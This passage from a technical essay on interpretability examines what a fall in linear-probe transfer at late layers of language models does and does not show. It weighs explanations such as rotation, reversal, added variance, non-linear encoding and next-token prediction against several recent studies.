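A late choice is also harmless if all the candidates lead to the same conclusion. The conversation probes of Kamiński and colleagues scored between 0.885 and 0.934 over all conversation turns at every layer of four models, so picking the best layer instead of the worst added at most 0.049. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) found a similar plateau in a 70-billion-parameter model, with balanced accuracies of 0.83 to 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. A probe on a much smaller model, which could only pick up properties of the prompts,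 reached 0.72. The larger model's advantage is at least 0.11 at every layer of the plateau, so choosing among those layers can't have produced it.

Scores near the maximum at every layer are less useful for comparing layers. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), probes had an AUROC of about 1 at every layer when the test sentences differed only in the biased wording. On more varied sentences, the best layer beat the last one by 0.009 to 0.060, and the best layer was layer 1 or 2 in five of eight cases. The easier test set alone would have wrongly made the choice of layer seem unimportant. But a search over layers can by itself produce a gain as large as the smallest gain here.

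The layer with the highest score is still a reasonable choice for someone who just needs a working detector. Selection bias makes the reported score too high, but it doesn't make another layer a better choice. The detector's expected performance should be estimated on texts that weren't used to choose the layer.

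## What a fall in transfer at late layers shows

Suppose a direction from the middle of a network separates the classes well at most layers but does much worse near the end. It's tempting to conclude that the model represents the concept in its middle layers. The argument has three steps:

1. The direction's transfer score falls at late layers.
2. The concept is therefore absent there.
3. The model therefore represents the concept in its middle layers.

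Selection bias or noise can make the measured fall in transfer look larger than it is. The fall also has to be in the late columns of the matrix, because low scores in the late rows mean only that directions from late layers fail on activations from earlier layers.

The second step is the weakest, because a direction can stop working at a layer for many reasons other than the concept's absence.

### Four last layers with poor transfer

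In the three-layer example, layer 1 has a class difference of (2, 0), a variance of 1 in every direction, and a direction of (1, 0) that scores 0.92 at its own layer. The table lists four possible last layers. Each last layer's own direction is its difference of means, and its variance is 1 unless the table lists another value.

| Class difference at the last layer | Layer 1's direction at the last layer | Last layer's own direction | Last layer's direction at layer 1 |
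|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0.3) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| (−2, 0) | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| (2, 0), with variance 16 on the first axis | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

With a difference of (0, 3), the concept is easier to read at the last layer than at layer 1, but it lies along a different axis. The concept is nearly absent only with (0, 0.3), where even the last layer's own direction barely beats chance. With (−2, 0), layer 1's direction still separates the classes well but ranks them in the wrong order.

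In the last case, the gap between the classes is the same as at layer 1, but noise has made the scores four times as spread out. The layer's own score is also 0.64, so a per-layer curve would look as if part of the signal had gone. But in reverse transfer, which tests the late direction at the earlier layer, the last layer's direction scores 0.92 at layer 1, so it still points along the original axis.

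A probe that corrects for covariance can sometimes remove this kind of noise. Suppose the second coordinate also has a variance of 16, and the two coordinates have a covariance of 15 because they share most of their noise. The Fisher discriminant has weights proportional to (16, −15). It subtracts most of the shared noise and scores 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the difference of means. If the noise in the two coordinates is independent, no linear probe can score above 0.64.

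Late layers sometimes cancel what earlier layers wrote. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes how one or two early layers write extreme values into a few coordinates of the residual stream. These values persist through the middle of the network until one or a few late layers write values of the same size with the opposite sign. Late layers could cancel a concept's signal in the same way, but these extreme values are a special case, so their removal isn't evidence that late layers cancel concepts in general.

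### What absence can mean

In a strict sense, a late layer can't lose information about the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformer language models turn different prompts into different hidden states, both before and after training. They also found no two prompts that gave the same state in billions of comparisons on six models, and they built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from the activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the proof depends on some conditions, all of which hold for GPT-2. Each hidden state therefore matches only one prompt, and the difficulty is in computing it.

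Whether a review is positive depends only on its text, so in principle one can always work it out from the last layer's activations. "Absent" in the second step can therefore only mean "hard to read". The proof doesn't show how hard, because two states count as different even if they differ only in the tenth decimal place.

*Rep2Text* (2025) suggests that how quickly a property becomes harder to recover in later layers can depend on how detailed it is. It trained a separate decoder for each of six layers of Llama-3.1-8B to reconstruct 16-token Wikipedia passages from the last token's activation. The decoders recovered sentence structure and overall meaning best around layer 10, and names of people and places best at layer 15. They recovered the topic about equally well from layer 10 to layer 20.

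### Telling the explanations apart

The two-dimensional example leaves out three other explanations. The first is that the late layer may encode the concept non-linearly. Suppose half of the positive texts lie at +3 on the first axis and half at −3, while the negative texts lie around 0. The class means are then equal and every linear direction scores 0.50, but a probe that measures distance from 0 scores 0.97.

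The signal may also be at a different token. Attention can copy a concept from the word that expresses it to a later token. For example, Gemma-3-27B seems to gather information about its choice of task at the end-of-turn marker. The original usually stays in place, so copying explains a fall only if some layer also removes or obscures the original. Finally, the last hidden state that the software returns may be the output of the final normalisation, which can change the scores even if the last layer left the concept unchanged.

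| Explanation | Transfer AUROC | Late layer's own linear probe | Late direction at the earlier layer | Other probes or tokens | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal mostly gone | About 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | All near chance | Swapping late activations between classes doesn't change behaviour that depends on the concept |
| New direction | About 0.5 | High | Often near 0.5 | Not needed | Removing the late direction changes that behaviour, if the model uses it |
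| Reversed order | Below 0.5 | High | Below 0.5 | Not needed | Stopping later layers from writing along the old direction restores the order |
| Too much variance | Above 0.5 but lower than before | Low, or high if it can subtract the noise | High | A covariance-corrected probe may help | Stopping later layers from writing along the old direction raises the score |
| Non-linear encoding | Often near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | A non-linear probe trained at the late layer works | Swapping activations changes behaviour, but adding a fixed vector doesn't |
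| Another token | Near 0.5 at the old token | Near 0.5 at the old token | Near 0.5 | Probes at other tokens work | Blocking attention to the old token removes the signal from the new one |
| Final normalisation | Changes suddenly at the last entry | May change there too | May change there too | Not needed | None: recording the activations before normalisation removes the fall |

These are typical patterns, and several explanations can apply at once. A network might rotate a concept and add noise at the same time.

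The first check should be how well a probe trained on the late layer itself performs, since this needs no new activations. If it scores well, the concept is readable at that layer and the second step of the argument fails. In Gilg and colleagues' study, for example, early-layer probes did poorly on late activations, but probes trained on the late layers did well on them.

Reverse transfer can rule out a change of direction that forward transfer seems to show. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied a model that runs the same layers four times, using probes that rank candidate answers by quality. In the fourth loop, probes from the first loop scored 0.11 to 0.21 lower than the fourth loop's own probes. But in the first loop, probes from the fourth loop worked about as well as the first loop's own. The differences were −0.021 and +0.009 at the two layers reported,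 while an unrelated direction would have scored 0.12 to 0.15 lower.

The first loop's probes probably transferred badly because their directions were poor estimates. Their accuracy in their own loop was only 0.40 to 0.43, with chance at 0.28. A weak signal at the extraction layer may therefore also cause poor transfer, and more training texts should reduce this problem. However, each loop uses the same weights, so a shared direction is more likely between loops than between the layers of an ordinary model.

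Non-linear probes need a control. The activations at any layer determine the whole prompt, so a powerful enough probe could recover almost any property of the prompt from them, including properties the model never computed. Training the same kind of probe on the embeddings shows how much the probe can compute by itself.

Results from only one token can't show whether a late fall in transfer affects the whole text or just that token. To check other tokens, a study can search layers and token positions together. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) did this for probes that detect negation. For each model, it selected one combination of layer and position by accuracy within each language, then tested the probes across four languages. Most language pairs transferred well.

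### Word order in Greek

Zacharopoulos and colleagues argue that late layers recode a property instead of losing it. Their sentences are in Greek, which marks subjects and objects with case endings, so the verb can come before or after its subject without changing the meaning. The sentences have the form "The teacher that the student likes is leaving". In one version, "the student" comes before "likes" in the relative clause, which they call the canonical order. In the other, "likes" comes first.

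Their main model was Llama-Krikri-8B-Base, a Greek and English model with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested its instruction-tuned version and Plutus-8B-Instruct, a variant trained further on Greek financial texts. The main experiment used 128 sentences, and a follow-up used 1,024 generated from the same templates and word lists.

Logistic regression probes could not distinguish the two orders from the tokens up to and including "that", as expected, because the two versions are identical up to that point. On the tokens after it, the probes scored above chance from early layers onward, did best in the middle layers, and declined towards chance in the last layers. Probes trained at any layer between about 5 and 19 also worked at many other layers, which suggests a stable format in that range.

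Zacharopoulos and colleagues trained a single probe on layers 20 to 31 and tested it on each layer from 0 to 19. Its AUROC was significantly below 0.5 over a continuous run of early layers. The signs of the probe weights also flipped around layer 22, so features that had indicated the non-canonical order now indicated the canonical one. The larger sentence set and the other two models showed the same overall pattern. Zacharopoulos and colleagues conclude that late layers shift the representation towards the canonical order.

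Instead of the residual stream itself, the probes received four numbers for each sentence and layer: the mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are) of the activations across tokens. Apart from the mean, these numbers don't add up from layer to layer as the residual stream does, so a class difference in them has no reason to persist by default. The full vectors may still separate the classes in late layers even when the four numbers no longer do.

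The most striking result is weaker evidence of directional recoding than it seems. Zacharopoulos and colleagues cite the fact that, in the run of early layers, the late probe labelled 99.3% of non-canonical sentences as canonical. But it also labelled 98.0% of canonical sentences as canonical, so it gave nearly every sentence the same label. A shifted threshold could cause this even if the direction still ranked the sentences correctly.

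The evidence for a reversal is therefore the AUROC below 0.5. If the scores in both classes followed bell curves with equal spread, the two percentages would imply an AUROC of about 0.39, a mild reversal. This estimate is fragile because, with 64 sentences of each kind, the gap between 99.3% and 98.0% is less than one sentence per layer.

An AUROC below 0.5 could also come from a late probe whose direction is partly arbitrary. The probe was trained on layers where the signal fades towards chance, while the early and middle layers separate the two orders much better. Suppose the four features are uncorrelated and equally scaled, and their best combination has an AUROC of 0.92 at some early layer. The middle 95% of random combinations then score between 0.11 and 0.89, and half of them score below 0.5. The significance test compared the scores with 0.5 rather than with this range. Low scores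 at many neighbouring layers add little evidence, because they all come from the same probe.

Pair leakage, the problem in Yen's random splits, might contribute too. The cross-validation folds were balanced by class, which doesn't by itself keep the two versions of a sentence in the same fold. The effect should be much smaller here, since a probe with four inputs can't memorise many sentences.

The sign flip is also hard to interpret. The sign score is the share of positive weights minus the share of negative ones, so with four weights it has only five possible values. When a layer barely separates the classes, the signs of its weights can be mostly noise. If the features are correlated, a weight can also change sign while the class difference in that feature stays the same. Plotting the class means of the four features at each layer would be more direct.

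The agreement across models and sentence sets makes chance a less likely explanation, although the three models are closely related. Zacharopoulos and colleagues say that confirming their account would require an intervention, and that their design can't distinguish the canonical order from a subject placed before its verb. They published the activations, so others can train probes on the full vectors and compare the late probe with random directions without running the models again.

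### Early probes that fail on late layers

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, tested transfer the other way, from early layers to late ones. They gave models short logic problems, such as whether "Alice is married to Alice" follows from "Alice is married to Bob" or contradicts it. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct almost always answered that the statement followed, so it got nearly all the entailments right and all the contradictions wrong. The probes predicted whether the model's answer was right, which for this model is almost the same as predicting whether the statement follows.

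The probes had an error rate of 0.75% in the first fifth of the layers. In the last two fifths, probes trained on early layers had an error rate of 86.1%. The corresponding rates were 3.2% and 86.3% for Gemma-4-E4B. The gap was much smaller for Qwen-3.5-9B, with rates of 33.7% and 58.5%.

A shifted threshold is a less likely explanation here than in the Greek study. If a probe tends to rank the classes correctly, its error rate can't exceed the share of the larger class, wherever the threshold lies. In the Llama model's main test set, 70% of the items were entailments, so with a similar mix, an error rate of 86% would mean that the probe tends to rank the classes in reverse.

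Yuan and Vlachos attribute the errors to failed contradictions drifting towards the entailments in late layers. That drift alone would produce errors only on the contradictions, which make up about 30% of such a set. Either the order reversed for both classes or the error rates refer to a different mix of items, and AUROCs would help show which. Yuan and Vlachos caution that a general shift or compression of the activations may also have contributed.

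They also report an error rate of 83.4% for a non-linear probe and conclude that the information can't be recovered non-linearly. If they trained this probe on early layers, as they did the linear one, the high error rate shows only that the probe's decision rule doesn't transfer. Testing for non-linear encoding requires training a non-linear probe on the late layers.

### Whether the middle is special

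The third step of the argument assumes that the middle of the network has a special role, but the layers where a property is readable differ between models. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) studied valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, in Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B. They had each model write nine stories for each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion. For each layer, they averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and removed components that also varied among neutral stories. They then found the first principal component of the resulting vectors, the axis along which they vary most, and correlated the emotions' positions on this axis with human ratings of valence.

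| | Stories by Apertus | Stories by Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 16 of 42 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Gemma, layer 17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Gemma, highest value after layer 17 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Apertus, layer 17 of 32 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Apertus, layer 21 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Apertus, layer 31 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

In Gemma, the correlation dropped sharply within a single layer, at 40% of depth, and did not recover. In Apertus, it was close to zero for most of the first half of the layers, rose steeply between layers 18 and 22, and stayed high. Saying that emotion is in the middle layers would therefore place it too late in Gemma and too early in Apertus.

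But the collapse in Gemma isn't good evidence that valence disappeared, because the first principal component follows whichever difference has the most variance, whether or not that is valence. Suppose valence accounts for a variance of 10 among the emotion vectors and some unrelated difference accounts for 9. If the unrelated difference rises to 11 at the next layer, the first principal component switches to it, and the component's correlation with valence drops from 1 to 0 even though valence still has a variance of 10.

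van der Ben and colleagues compared layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same items and equals 1 if the arrangements differ only by rotation and scale. In the example above, CKA would be 0.995. In Gemma, it was at least 0.73 between any two layers, and they conclude that the valence information is preserved. That is plausible, but CKA covers all the differences among the emotions together. A regression that predicts held-out valence ratings from the late activations would test valence directly.

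The low values in the first half of Apertus may have a similar cause, though nobody has tested this. On the model's own stories, the correlation was between 0.015 and 0.016 at every layer from 2 to 9, as it would be if the same unrelated axis dominated all of those layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that a single token with a very large activation creates a dominant axis of this kind, and an average over all the tokens in a story would include such a token.

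*Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* (Bouwens) also found differences between models. Bouwens trained probes at each layer of four instruction-tuned models to classify prompts into 16 task categories, such as logical reasoning. One difference he lists is a drop in accuracy at late layers in Mistral-7B. The study had only 215 prompts, or about 13 per category, and the order in which categories became readable depended heavily on preprocessing. That order's rank correlation with the default method's order was 0.287 with raw activations and 0.101 after scaling each activation to length 1. The late drop in Mistral therefore needs confirmation with more prompts.

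Other properties show no late fall. In *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), probes identified which of five categories a system prompt belonged to with over 85% accuracy at every layer of 14 models, against a chance level of 21%. With only 19 prompts, however, a probe could do well by recognising individual prompts unless every cross-validation fold held out whole prompts. The 70-billion-parameter model in *From Behavior to Mechanism* had a plateau that lasted until layer 76. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) trained probes to distinguish sentiment, arithmetic and question-answering inputs, and found both patterns in one model family. Accuracy levelled off at its highest values in the final layers of GPT2-medium but peaked in the middle layers of the smaller distilgpt2.

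A fall in transfer may also be temporary. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to identify the input token from its activation. The probes were most accurate in the earliest layers and least accurate around the middle, after which accuracy partly recovered before falling again near the end. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) report that some features found in early layers reappear in later ones. A transfer matrix that stops before the last layers, or includes only every fifth layer, can miss such a recovery.

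It's more precise to say at which layers a linear probe can read a concept, and at which layers changing it affects the output, than to say the concept is "represented in the middle". That phrase would be vague even with a clear peak in the middle and a real loss at the end, because Henry points out that concepts form over many layers, and Gemma-3-27B has a gap between its reading and steering layers.

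### Predictive information at the last layer

*The Generalization Ridge* (Chang, Deng and Chen, 2025) estimated the mutual information between the last token's activation and the correct next token, which is how much the activation reduces uncertainty about that token. It did this at every layer of four fine-tuned models, including Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of GPT-2. The estimate usually peaked in the upper middle layers and fell before the output, even though the last layer clearly needs this information.

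Chang and colleagues' clearest figures come from GPT2-small on an artificial task, where the model has to continue a number sequence hidden among random numbers. They also recorded the accuracy of answers read directly from each layer.

| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy on familiar sequences | Accuracy on new kinds of sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 71.9% | 53.5% |
| 11 | 0.32 | 99.9% | 40.4% |
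| 12 | 0.14 | 100.0% | 38.6% |

The estimate fell by more than half at the last layer, but accuracy barely changed. On familiar sequences, the last layer's activation always gave the right answer, so it contained all the information about the answer that any layer could. The fall in the estimate therefore can't reflect a loss of that information.

The fall more likely reflects a change in how the activations are arranged. The method compares the similarity between pairs of activations with the similarity between the corresponding answers, using the same fixed scale at every layer. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates may be sensitive to the geometry of the representation. The final normalisation is another possible cause, because the fall in GPT2-small comes entirely at layer 12. However, when they cut the model to eight layers, the estimate rose through the final layer, which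 counts against normalisation as the only cause.

Chang and colleagues interpret the pattern as a shift from general rules to memorised ones. Accuracy on new sequences was highest at layer 10, which supports this to some extent. They also froze the model and learned one multiplier for each layer's output on the new kinds of sequence. This adds little support, because the last layer's multiplier fell only from 1 to 0.9956 and accuracy rose only from 70.53% to 70.54%.

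### Later layers and the next token

A defender of the original argument can reply that the late fall has a known cause. A language model's output is a prediction of the next token, so its last layers may shift from representing the text to computing that prediction.

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) gives evidence for such a change. It fitted a translator like the tuned lens at each layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models and divided each network into three phases. In the last phase, which covered 21% of depth on average, large updates in a few directions write the winning token along its vector in the output matrix. The prediction begins earlier, though. In two 32-billion-parameter models, the translator at layer 1 already ranked the model's final choice first about 20% of the time.

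*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) reports that as models get better at prediction, the layers that predict best become more separate from the layers that best describe the input. In *Where meaning lives* (2026), linear probes for word meanings rarely did best at the final layer. This held across model architectures, including encoders, so the pattern isn't limited to models that predict the next token.

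The reply gives a reason for the fall but doesn't identify which kind of fall it is. Writing the next token could add variance along the old direction, cancel the old signal, or leave that signal intact while the model adds a new one. So the reply doesn't establish that the concept is absent. It also can't easily explain the collapse of valence in Gemma-4-E4B, which happened at 40% of depth. If that model resembles the ones Lombardo and colleagues studied, its final phase would begin much later.

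The most direct test is to change whether the next token depends on the concept. A researcher could follow each film review with either "Sentiment:" or "Number of words:" and build a transfer matrix for each prompt from the activations at the colon. If late layers keep only the information used to predict the next token, their sentiment probes should do well after "Sentiment:" and worse after "Number of words:". If transfer falls equally after both prompts, next-token prediction is a poor explanation for the fall.

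*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) fits the reply: its probes for the grammatical structure of code did well in early layers, worse in the middle and better again in the upper layers. The paper suggests that the model needs this structure to write valid code. But the study didn't vary what the model had to write next, so it can't rule out other reasons for the recovery.

The researcher could also recompute the late columns using only positive and negative film reviews for which the model predicts nearly the same next tokens. If next-token information had been adding noise along the old direction, the transfer score should rise. If it doesn't, she should look for a reversal, a new direction or a real loss.

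Comparing models of different depths is another way to test whether the final phase causes the fall in transfer. Lombardo and colleagues found that the final phase lasts for about the same number of layers in small and large models of a family, while the middle phase grows with depth. If the final phase is the cause, the fall should start about the same number of layers before the output in each model. A fall that always starts at the same fraction of depth, such as 70%, would point to another cause.

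In all of these tests, the concept can be confounded with the answer word. If positive reviews always lead to the word "positive", a probe at a late layer may detect the word the model is about to write instead of the sentiment of the review. Steering has the same problem. When Yuan and Vlachos added a late-layer vector meant to correct the failure on contradictions, Llama's accuracy on entailments it had previously got right fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the vector pushed the model towards the word "contradiction" whatever the problem. Using A and B as answers, and varying which one means positive across prompts, would separate the sentiment from the answer.
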